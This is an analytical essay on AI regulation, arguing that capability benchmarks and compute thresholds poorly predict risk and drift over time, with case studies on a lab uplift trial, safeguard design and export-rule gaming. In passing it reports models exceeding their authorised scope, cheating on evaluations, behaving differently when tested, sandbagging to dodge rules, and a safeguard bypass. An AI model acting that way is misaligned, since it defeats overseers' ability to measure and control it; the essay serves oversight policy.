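Even if a regulator could measure each model's capability exactly, two models with the same score could pose very different risks. One might give criminals more practical help, overstep its instructions more often, have weaker safeguards, or reach a thousand times as many people.

### Test scores and practical help

The best evidence on whether a model's skill on tests translates into practical help for people comes from a randomised trial in a biology laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The core sequence of three tasks was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that gene therapies use as a carrier. Together, these three resemble the process of building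 a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the methods, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Participants could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were off, so blocked requests can't explain the result. The researchers had picked these models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. On that test, o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities (Götting et al., 2025).

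Anyone who took such scores as a measure of practical help would have expected a large effect, and the people who planned and forecast the trial did expect one:

| Completed the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | 12.0% | 27.0% |
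| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but this doesn't show that the models gave no help. The success rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate with the internet alone, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate with the internet alone is 6.6%, the rate with language models could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. One more success in the language-model group would have made the two results almost equal.

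Hong and colleagues calculated that if language models doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about 36% of the time. Because so few people finished, the result would not give a regulator proof that the models were safe.

The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. They chose this analysis after the trial had ended with few completions, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered outcome. Still, the upper end of the interval makes a fivefold effect on novices unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

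The models seem to have been most useful for getting started. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. If the models had no effect, chance would produce a difference in success at least this large about 6% of the time. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants had to pass the early steps to reach the later ones, so an early lead carries over.

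Part of the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results probably arises because experts write benchmark questions in precise technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials, and participants who used the models requested the right materials no more often than those who didn't. Two in five participants with language models never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

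A trained user might get far more than a novice from the same capability. In its June 2026 launch announcement for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that its protein designers had used the model to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. This is the company's own estimate, made without a control group, and it concerns a newer model and a different task. Anthropic also widened its biology filters, partly because it had become concerned about well-resourced attackers as well as amateurs. A single score can't show that a model helps specialists a lot but novices only a little.

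The trial also can't show whether a model that scores ten points higher on a virology test gives more help, which matters for setting a cut-off. It compared having language models with having none, and participants could switch between models as they liked. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models, and both the models and people's skill in using them have improved since the summer of 2025.

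### What a system tends to do

Capability tests try to draw out the best a model can do, but they don't record what it does without being asked. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The reported problem was the model's behaviour, so a trigger based on capability alone would not have detected it.

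The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found in simulations that GPT-6 Astra exceeded its assigned scope far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TNW. Astra is also more capable, so some of the difference may reflect its greater ability to complete the actions it attempts.

METR's tests of Sol come closer to a comparison at equal capability, because Sol cheated unusually often while its standard time horizon was about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's. But the tests don't fully separate capability from the tendency to cheat, since the cheating itself shortened Sol's horizon.

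Capability can also rise without a matching change in behaviour. Anthropic reports that an automated assessment found similarly low levels of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or cooperation with misuse, in Mythos 5 and the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. The company designed and ran this assessment itself, and models may behave better when they recognise a test. If the finding is right, a regulator who inferred behaviour from capability would have misjudged one of these models.

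Capability determines how much damage a bad tendency can do. When an agent that can only edit documents exceeds its instructions in one task out of a thousand, its user has to undo some changes. The same rate is intolerable in an agent that can break into other companies' computers. How much a tendency matters also depends on the kind of harm. An agent that never exceeds its instructions is less likely to escape its developer's control, but it is no safer when a criminal instructs it to commit crimes.

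### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 had classifiers that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying the model, and passed them to Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had no such classifiers for cybersecurity. More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions triggered no classifier, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed essentially like Mythos 5.

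The US government at first treated the two models alike. Its export controls of 12 June barred foreign nationals from both, and because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, it suspended both for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter, but the company understood the concern to be about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards.

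Two weeks later, the government treated the two models differently. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June the Commerce Department allowed "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Constantin (2026) in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the controls on both ended on 30 June.

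| | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | Same as Mythos 5 | Same as Fable 5 |
| Cybersecurity requests | Classifiers pass them to Opus 4.8 | The model answers them |
| Intended users | General public | Selected organisations |
| From 12 June | Suspended | Suspended |
| From 26 June | Suspended | Available to trusted US partners |
| From 1 July | Available worldwide | Available to partners, with wider access under discussion |

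Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first. A rule based on capability would have treated the two versions identically throughout, and one based on safeguards would have released Fable 5 first. The most likely explanation is that the government knew who would be using Mythos 5, though it has not published its reasoning.

The underlying model was the same on 30 June as on 12 June, but its safeguards had changed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. In a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity, and the quoted passage does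 not mention any benchmark.

The episode also raised the question of what attackers could already do without Fable 5. Amazon researchers discovered the bypass and used it to get the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic then found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 identified the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. If these results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new.

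Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It also says that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre considers both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the administration reportedly directed the centre to stop publishing reports of its model assessments, so outsiders have only the company's account. The principle behind Anthropic's comparison is still sound. The risk from a release depends on how much it adds to the tools people already have, and a model with the same score can add a great deal one year and very little the next.

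A rule's drafters still have to decide whether it should classify the model or the deployed system. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but a cyber benchmark would put Fable 5 at the bottom of the scale and Mythos 5 at the top. Anthropic ran cyber evaluations with Fable 5 set to refuse blocked requests, and the classifiers stopped it from making any progress. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any model in the world.

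The argument for classifying the model is that safeguards can fail. Anthropic's evaluations didn't include attempts to get round the classifiers, so the result of zero is better evidence about ordinary users than about determined attackers. In brief early testing, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole range of blocked behaviour. A developer can also loosen its classifiers at any time, and a thief who copies the model's weights gets the model without the classifiers.

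But a rule that ignores safeguards treats careful and careless developers alike, so it gives neither a reason to spend money on them. It would also have kept Fable 5 from the public because of abilities that most of its users couldn't access.

Much of this conflict disappears if each duty depends on tests of whatever poses the risk it addresses. A duty to guard the weights against theft should depend on tests of the model without safeguards, and should be the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Conditions on release should depend on tests of the deployed system by people trying to break its safeguards. When a developer publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards, so the deployed system is as dangerous as the model without safeguards and one classification is enough.

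### How many people use it

The two versions also differed in how many people could use them. Anthropic's June statement described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", while a source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions had access to Mythos 5. Suppose that one user in 10 million would use the model for a serious attack and could get past any safeguards. There would be about 30 such people among 300 million users, but the expected number among 20,000 employees of selected organisations would be 0.002, and vetting should reduce it further.

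Accidental harm also grows with use, so a more capable system can cause more harm in total even as its answers improve. Suppose a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice once in a million conversations. A more capable successor halves that rate but attracts ten times as many users because it is so much better, so it causes five times as much harm. A capability trigger might catch the successor, but because of its capability rather than its wide use, and it would miss an equally popular chatbot that was cheaper and less capable.

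Wide use creates dependence too. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks build on frontier models. When access to Anthropic's models stopped for 19 days in June, customers learned that a government decision could cut off a critical supplier without warning. The disruption came from how much people relied on the models, so losing a less capable model embedded just as deeply in hospitals' software would have caused a similar problem.

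Some laws therefore also use the number of users as a criterion. But a model with few users isn't necessarily safe, since a developer may use its most capable system only internally, where it could still be stolen or act against instructions.

### How much of the risk the tests cover

A benchmark score can inform a judgement about a risk only if the benchmark contains tasks related to that risk. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined whether six well-known benchmarks do by comparing them with the EU's code of practice, which sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The code names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm. It also lists capabilities and tendencies that providers should evaluate.

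The researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each of 194,955 questions with the capabilities and tendencies it tests. They then assigned these labels to the four risks and totaled the labels for each risk. The last column below counts only the labels for the capability most closely tied to each risk.

| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | On the central capability |
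|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642, on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17, on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31, on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0, on evading oversight, self-replication or AI research |

The 88.2% figure overstates how well the benchmarks cover manipulation. Almost all of it comes from questions labelled as tests of hallucination (stating false things as fact) or of social bias. MMLU, a huge collection of exam questions, supplies most of the hallucination labels, because the labelling treats a wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination. But getting a chemistry question wrong is not manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, concern manipulation itself.

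The total also counts some questions more than once. The bias benchmark BBQ has 58,492 questions but 59,818 labels that count towards manipulation. The other three shares have a similar weakness. Most of the 844 questions under loss of control are about misalignment, and Prandi and colleagues note that these mainly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

The small numbers are less certain than they look. The researchers checked the language model's labels against those of human experts on a sample of 597 questions. Agreement was good overall, but at the reported rates a sample of that size would probably contain no questions on CBRN or offensive cyber capabilities, so the check provides almost no evidence of how accurately the language model found such questions. The zeros for loss of control are easier to believe, because exam questions are a poor way to test whether a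 system can copy itself or hide from its overseers.

The choice of benchmarks explains much of the result. Prandi and colleagues selected benchmarks that developers commonly report, plus one newer exam, and excluded pure tests of coding and mathematics. They did not include specialised tests of biology or hacking, which several developers use. Counting questions is also a crude way to measure coverage. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions but measures a model's capability in virology better than the 115,700 questions in MMLU.

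So the study shows that a regulator can't learn much about these risks from popular general benchmarks, however many questions they contain. The same concern applies to the JRC's worked example, since none of its four benchmarks targets any of the code's four risks. The study doesn't show that developers leave these risks untested.

### When a low score is enough

The best argument for capability triggers is that several severe harms require certain capabilities. A model that can't find or exploit flaws in software can't help with an attack that depends on doing so, whatever its tendencies, its safeguards or the number of its users. A low score can therefore rule a model out as a source of such harm, even if many high-scoring models are harmless.

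Suppose that 20 of 100 models score above a cut-off and that four models are dangerous, all of them among the 20. Only one in five high-scoring models is dangerous, but the cut-off correctly clears the other 80. If a high score leads only to a closer review, this is a good rule, because it avoids 80 reviews without missing a dangerous model. De Mooy similarly calls training compute "a screen, not a definition of risk", and would pair any trigger with tests for dangerous capabilities and an analysis of how the developer releases the model and how many people it reaches.

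Fable 5's safeguards rely on the same reasoning. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), when the classifiers detect a risky request, they pass it to Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete it. Yet Opus 4.8 could find the same software flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon report. Its lower capability may rule out the most difficult attacks but not easier ones.

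A low benchmark score can't rule out harms that require little capability. Persuasion is one example, since even small open models were persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. Bad medical advice is another, and weaker models probably give more of it.

A regulator who wants to exclude models because of low scores also needs a separate test for each harm, one that measures the particular ability the harm requires. A general composite can't do this for a DNA model like Evo 2, and Prandi and colleagues' figures suggest that many general benchmarks can't do it for CBRN and cyber risks.

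Errors that lower scores matter most, because a model that scores below the cut-off is not reviewed. A dangerous model may therefore be missed if it runs out of tokens, as DeepSeek-R1 did in the JRC's tests, or if its developer makes little effort to get a good result. A model that has memorised the answers to a test gets an inflated score, but this only leads to an unnecessary review. A low score justifies skipping the review only if testers have tried hard to get a high one, with good tools and several attempts, and the result is still well below the cut-off.

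A model may also need to supply only part of the required ability. An unskilled attacker needs help with every step, but an expert may be stuck on just one, which a fairly weak model might solve. Tools and other models can also fill gaps. De Mooy notes that important capabilities increasingly come from several models working together. Testers who examine each model on its own could clear every part of a system that is dangerous as a whole.

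The argument is strongest for harms that demand a great deal from the system itself, such as carrying out a complex cyberattack with little human help. Even then, whoever sets the cut-off has to know how much capability the harm requires, and the laboratory trial shows how hard that is to find out. Models that outscored expert virologists on a test did not measurably increase the number of novices who completed the work. Novices may need a more capable model, or these models may already be capable enough and the trial was too small to detect their effect. If the cut-off is higher than the level the harm requires, the trigger will miss dangerous models even when every score is accurate. While that level is unknown, a cautious regulator has to set the cut-off low and accept that most of the models above it will be harmless.

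## How a trigger loses accuracy after it is adopted

A cut-off score that sorts models well when a rule takes effect can sort them badly a year later. Better training methods let smaller and cheaper models reach it, while the best models come to score far above it. Developers also learn what the cut-off is, and some will have reasons to keep their models' scores below it.

### Magic's 50% line

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programmers, published its AGI Readiness Policy in July 2024. The company postponed a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities until one of its models scored more than 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-competition problems. Magic would then have to add the tests to its policy before it released the model or developed it much further. The line was slightly above the scores of leading models at the time, but much smaller models have since crossed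 it:

| Model | Released | Parameters | LiveCodeBench problems used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | Not disclosed | December 2023 to June 2024 | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Not disclosed | December 2023 to June 2024 | 43.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | January 2025 | 14 billion | August 2024 to January 2025 | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | August 2025 | 4 billion | February to May 2025 | 55.2% |
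| VibeThinker-1.5B | November 2025 | 1.5 billion | Version 6 | 51.1% |

DeepSeek measured the first three scores. Alibaba tested its own model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, and the social media company Weibo tested its own, VibeThinker. Weibo trained VibeThinker mainly for mathematics and programming contests, so its score doesn't mean it matches GPT-4 Turbo in general. Magic's rule would still require the full set of tests for VibeThinker, which is small enough to run on a phone.

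The benchmark has changed too. Its maintainers keep adding recent problems, because models may have seen the older ones in training. The first version had 400 problems and the sixth had 1,055. VibeThinker scored 55.9% on version 5 and 51.1% on version 6, so a cut-off of 53% would have put it in the class only on version 5. Magic's policy didn't specify a version.

LiveCodeBench also includes several kinds of task. Magic presumably meant code generation, the task whose score people usually quote. In another task, the model predicts the output of a program. The benchmark's own paper, *LiveCodeBench* (2024), gives results on this task for 33 models. None reached 50% when they answered directly, but ten did when they first reasoned step by step. GPT-4o's score rose from 39.1% to 91.0%.

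It is less clear that the 50% line is now wrong. A model that scores 50% now can program about as well as one that scored 50% in 2024, if the problems are equally hard. If that level of skill was dangerous then, it may still be, and a trigger that catches hundreds of small models is working as intended. But Magic appears to have chosen the line as a sign that its models were reaching the frontier, where nobody yet knew what a model could do, and a score of 50% no longer indicates that. Magic also had a second threshold, based on private benchmarks, that compared its models with the best public ones and would have risen as those models improved.

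### Compute thresholds drift in two directions

Compute thresholds age in a similar way. The first model known to have passed the American states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. That October, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts still put only a few models above it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected how quickly the number would grow:

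| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

In the median scenario of the May 2025 projection, the compute used for the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, it grows tenfold relative to a fixed threshold every 18 months.

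These figures probably understate how many models a regulator would have to handle. Epoch AI counted only "notable" models, such as highly cited or widely used ones, and counted a model and its later variants, such as DeepSeek-V3 and R1, as one. At the much lower level of 10^23 FLOP, Epoch knew of at least 324 models but classified only 156 as notable. However, most of the duties in California's law apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. If the same few companies train most of the 235 models, the number of companies with duties will grow much more slowly than the number of models.

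*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, uses Epoch's projection to argue that the 10^26 threshold will soon cover far more models than its drafters intended. It also points out the opposite problem, that more efficient training and distillation let developers reach the same capability with less and less compute. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated from older language models that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 a little over two years later.

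If legislators want to cover only the few most advanced models, most of the 235 will be false positives. If they are worried about a particular level of capability, such as carrying out a cyberattack alone, it may be entirely right for the class to grow, but the efficient models below the threshold will be false negatives. Raising the threshold would reduce the false positives but increase the false negatives.

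New York's legislature tried to address part of the second problem in its RAISE Act, which originally covered distilled models as well as models above the compute threshold. Amendments in March 2026 removed that provision and adopted California's wording. The change made it easier to comply with both states' laws, but it left small models with a large model's abilities outside the class.

### Fixed and moving cut-offs

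One response is to raise the cut-off as the best models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that the regulator review their composite every six months to replace saturated benchmarks, choose a new cut-off, and update the test instructions. They count a benchmark as saturated when the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. If faulty questions make the maximum unattainable, the regulator could set a lower one.

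Each review would also change the formula. New benchmarks have new means, spreads and weights, so a composite score can't be carried over from one edition to the next. The regulator would have to run its reference model on the new tests, and developers would have to retest models near the threshold. This is manageable if the reference model is still available, but companies withdraw old models.

A trigger can become outdated in less than six months. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol broadly in July 2026 and Astra, which scored eight times as high on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3, in September. A cut-off based on July's best models would have been far too low by September to identify only the most advanced models.

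*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of AI companies, uses a definition that moves continuously. It defines frontier systems as general-purpose ones "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" in performance. On a benchmark, the cut-off would be the best score that any model had achieved a year earlier. Nobody would have to choose a reference model, but a benchmark less than a year old would first have to be run on last year's models.

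A regulator can also set a fixed cut-off and transfer it to new tests. Under METR's template policy for developers whose models are well behind the frontier, a developer may run only low-cost evaluations while its models stay below a general capability threshold, which the template ties to the frontier of early 2024. If a benchmark becomes too easy, testers can run frontier models from early 2024 on a harder one and use their scores as the new cut-off. This avoids saturation, but the class of models above the cut-off still grows as ordinary models overtake those of early 2024.

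| Rule | How the cut-off changes | Likely problem over time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score, such as Magic's 50% | It doesn't | The benchmark changes or becomes too easy |
| Frontier of a stated date, as in METR's template | The score changes when testers switch benchmarks, but the level of capability stays the same | The class keeps growing |
| Reference model, as in the JRC study | The regulator chooses a new one every six months | The cut-off is out of date between reviews, and models leave the class |
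| One year behind the best, as in Brundage and colleagues' definition | It rises with last year's record | Models leave the class automatically |

Jurisdictions also differ in who can update a threshold. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year and makes recommendations to the Legislature, which would have to amend the law. California's process is slower, but it makes the rule harder to weaken without a public decision.

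### When a model leaves the class

A moving cut-off can end the duties attached to a model because other models improved. In the JRC table, switching the reference model from GPT-4o to o1-preview would remove seven of the nine models from the class, although none of them had changed.

Suppose one of the seven could help an unskilled attacker break into hospital networks. It could still do so after the switch. If its developer had published the weights, copies would still be in circulation, and the hospitals might still be running the same software. A definition based on rank describes this danger poorly, because what an attacker can do to a hospital doesn't depend on whether a better model exists.

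The best reply is that the model now adds less risk. Once several other models have the same ability, an attacker loses little if this one becomes unavailable. Anthropic made a version of this argument about the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Defenders can also use the better models to find and repair the flaws the older one could exploit. Regulators also have limited staff, and they know least about the newest models.

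The argument about improved defences is convincing for some harms but much less so for others. A company can patch a software flaw in days once someone has found it, but many hospitals and factories take years to replace old systems. In biology, a new vaccine or a stock of protective equipment takes far longer to prepare than a patch, and better AI models don't automatically provide either. A regulator who relies on improved defences should therefore check that they exist before the duties lapse.

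The argument about spread has a more basic weakness. Suppose ten developers offer equally dangerous models without safeguards. Each model adds almost no risk on its own, since attackers could use the other nine if it were removed. A rule that excuses each model for this reason would excuse all ten, even though requiring effective safeguards on all of them would leave attackers with no unprotected model to use.

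In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published frameworks of 12 companies. They found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues also note that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from weakening. Outsiders would have the same difficulty with a regulator that moved a cut-off twice a year without keeping such a record.

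The harm from an early exit depends on the duty. Giving defenders early access to a model makes sense only while its abilities are new, so that duty should end when the frontier moves on. Protecting the weights against theft becomes less useful once anyone can download an equally capable model. But a duty to report serious incidents is useful as long as people use the model. Ending that duty because competitors have improved would leave the regulator with less information about a model that may have more users than ever.

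Relative definitions can also cover harmless models, because some model is always the most advanced. If the AI Act had existed in 2019, GPT-2 would have met its definition of high-impact capabilities, though it could barely write a coherent page.

### Deliberate underperformance

So far developers have simply been building better models, but a developer who wants to avoid the duties may also try to get a lower score. Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss two ways to do this. In strategic underperformance, the developer makes the model worse, either on all the benchmarks or on the one that lowers the composite most. In strategic underelicitation, the model keeps its abilities, but the developer tests it in a way that doesn't bring them out.

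The composite is fairly resistant to the first method when a model is far above the cut-off, because a reviewer would probably notice the drop in scores needed to get below it. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 would have a composite of about 3.26. To get R1 below the GPT-4o cut-off of 0.993 by lowering only its GPQA-diamond score, DeepSeek would have to reduce that score from 71.5% to about 2%, far below what guessing would produce. If DeepSeek lowered the scores on all four tests equally, each would have to fall by about 22 percentage points.

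The tiered procedure removes much of this protection, because a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, the first test, is not tested further. R1's score would have to drop from 84.0% to just under 65%, while GPT-4o, at 73.5%, would have to lose less than nine points. A developer could therefore concentrate on lowering the score on a single cheap test.

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose forbidding developers from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose violations. They also suggest that the regulator might keep hidden test sets. A model that had learned to get the public questions wrong would do better on similar hidden ones.

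This comparison can detect only large differences. With 198 questions in each set, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points and the difference between them has one of about 5 points, so the scores would have to be roughly 10 points apart to make chance an unlikely explanation. The regulator would need about 2,100 questions in each set to detect a difference of 3 points. It would therefore be very hard to catch a developer whose model needed to lose only a few points to fall below the cut-off. A developer could also weaken a whole skill instead of particular answers, and the model would then do equally badly on both sets.

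The study relies on detailed instructions for the question-and-answer tests to guard against weak elicitation. The authors therefore think weak elicitation is unlikely on those tests and easier on agentic ones, where the choice of tools matters more. Their own result for R1, which ran out of tokens, is a reason to doubt this. The instructions don't set a token limit, so a developer could deliberately choose one that is too small and still claim to have followed every instruction.

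The study also suggests that the regulator's result should replace the developer's if the regulator gets a much better score "with the same methods" that the developer claimed to use. That would expose a developer who lied about the test, but not one who openly reported a small token limit, because the regulator would use the same limit and get the same poor score. The regulator therefore needs to be free to use better methods than the developer did.

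The remaining deterrent in the study is reputation. Companies use these benchmarks to advertise their models, so a low score could put off customers. This is plausible for well-known tests and large reductions in score. Few companies that compete with OpenAI and Anthropic would publish an MMLU-Pro score 19 points below what their model can do, and no developer is publicly known to have done so to stay out of a legal class. But benchmark triggers are so new that developers have had little opportunity to try it.

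Reputation is a much weaker deterrent in other situations. Customers won't notice a loss of one or two points, which may be enough to keep a model below the cut-off. They also won't see a score that goes only to the regulator. If a company uses a model only internally, it has no customers to disappoint. Reputation is least useful for dangerous-capability tests, which matter most to a risk trigger. A low score on a test of weapons knowledge, for example, is good publicity because it makes the model look safe.

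A developer might also test one version of a model and sell another. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it ranked second, but the version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. Meta wanted a higher rank, but a developer could use the same method to get a lower score. Outsiders found the difference within days because they could use both versions. They couldn't have done this if one version had gone only to a government laboratory.

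Apart from anything their developers intend, models may themselves behave differently when they are under test.

### Chips built for the export rules

In one well-documented case, a company designed a computer chip around published limits. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if its processing performance (trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

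Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a computing performance score of 4,992 and a data exchange rate of 600 gigabytes a second. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 was not covered, because a chip had to meet both conditions. Nvidia later made the H800, a similarly modified version of its faster H100.

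The Commerce Department closed this gap on 17 October 2023, a year after the original rule. It dropped the condition on data exchange and added one on performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The A800 and H800 now needed a licence. In the meantime, Chinese companies had been able to buy them, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

Nvidia responded with the H20:

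| | A100 | A800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing performance | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 |
| Data exchange with other chips | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Licence needed under the 2022 rule | Yes | No | No |
| Licence needed under the 2023 rule | Yes | Yes | No |

Under the 2023 rule, a chip with a density of at least 1.6 needed a licence, or at least a notification to the government, if its performance reached 2,400. For a chip with a density of 3.2 or more, the performance limit was 1,600. The H20 had a performance of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, just below the 2,400 and 3.2 limits. It calculated much more slowly than the H100 but read data from its memory faster, which is useful when a model generates answers. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence.

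The rules forced Nvidia to give up real performance each time. The A800 was worse than the A100 for large training runs, and the H20 was a much slower chip. But the measure tracked its target much less closely than before, because Nvidia had designed the products just below the threshold to be as useful as possible within the limit. A regulator who had studied the chips on sale in 2022 would not have found any like them.

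A benchmark trigger may be easier to design around than a limit on chip specifications. Nvidia had to make a different product, and anyone who bought one could check its specifications. An AI developer may be able to lower a score by changing settings and still sell the full model. This could also take longer to discover, since only the developer may know how well the model does under better conditions.

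A response like Nvidia's to a training compute threshold would produce a cluster of models just below it. Epoch AI mentions two models trained with just under 10^25 FLOP, Yi-Lightning and Llama 3 70B. Two models are too few to be evidence of a cluster, and their developers may have stopped because more training wasn't worth the money. Once there are enough models, a regulator could look for a cluster if developers also report the compute of models below the threshold.

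### Public and secret benchmarks

Nvidia could design the A800 around the limits because they were public. A secret benchmark like the one under Executive Order 14409 is harder to game, because developers can't train a model on the answers to questions they haven't seen or aim just below a cut-off they don't know. Another reason to keep a cyber benchmark secret is that its tasks might include working attacks or reveal which systems the government is most worried about.

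Secrecy protects less against deliberate underperformance than against memorised answers. The order states that the benchmark concerns advanced cyber capabilities, so a developer could weaken a model's hacking skills in general or submit a version that refuses such tasks. Companies also learn something about the cut-off each time the government classifies one of their models. If one model is covered and a slightly less skilled one is not, the cut-off must be somewhere between them.

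Critics such as the Federation of American Scientists mainly object that secrecy also hides mistakes. OpenAI could find the defects in SWE-bench Verified because it had the tasks and the hidden tests. A developer that the NSA classifies wrongly has no comparable way to find out why.

Errors can still be found in a secret benchmark. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath even though most of its problems are private. But Epoch chose to review its own benchmark and publish the result. The public can't tell whether the NSA conducts similar reviews or has moved the cut-off since August, so outsiders can't know whether the trigger is already outdated.

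A fully public benchmark, by contrast, lets developers calculate their own class in advance, repeat one another's tests and appeal against a mistake. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore want all the questions to be available if developers are to test their own models. Similarly, in its annual review of the state's definitions, the California Department of Technology has to consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, and whether the determination could be simpler. A classified score would be hard for outsiders to verify. The drawback of public questions is that models can memorise the answers.

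The questions, the test conditions, the cut-off and the results can each be public or secret. Keeping the questions secret does the most to prevent memorisation, and there is little reason to hide the harness, the token limit or the scoring rule. Publishing the cut-off makes it easier for companies to aim below it, but they need to know it to predict their duties. If a rule is compulsory and carries heavy penalties, its cut-off should therefore usually be public. A secret cut-off is more acceptable in a voluntary scheme, provided that companies can really refuse to take part. Conner doubts that they can under Executive Order 14409.

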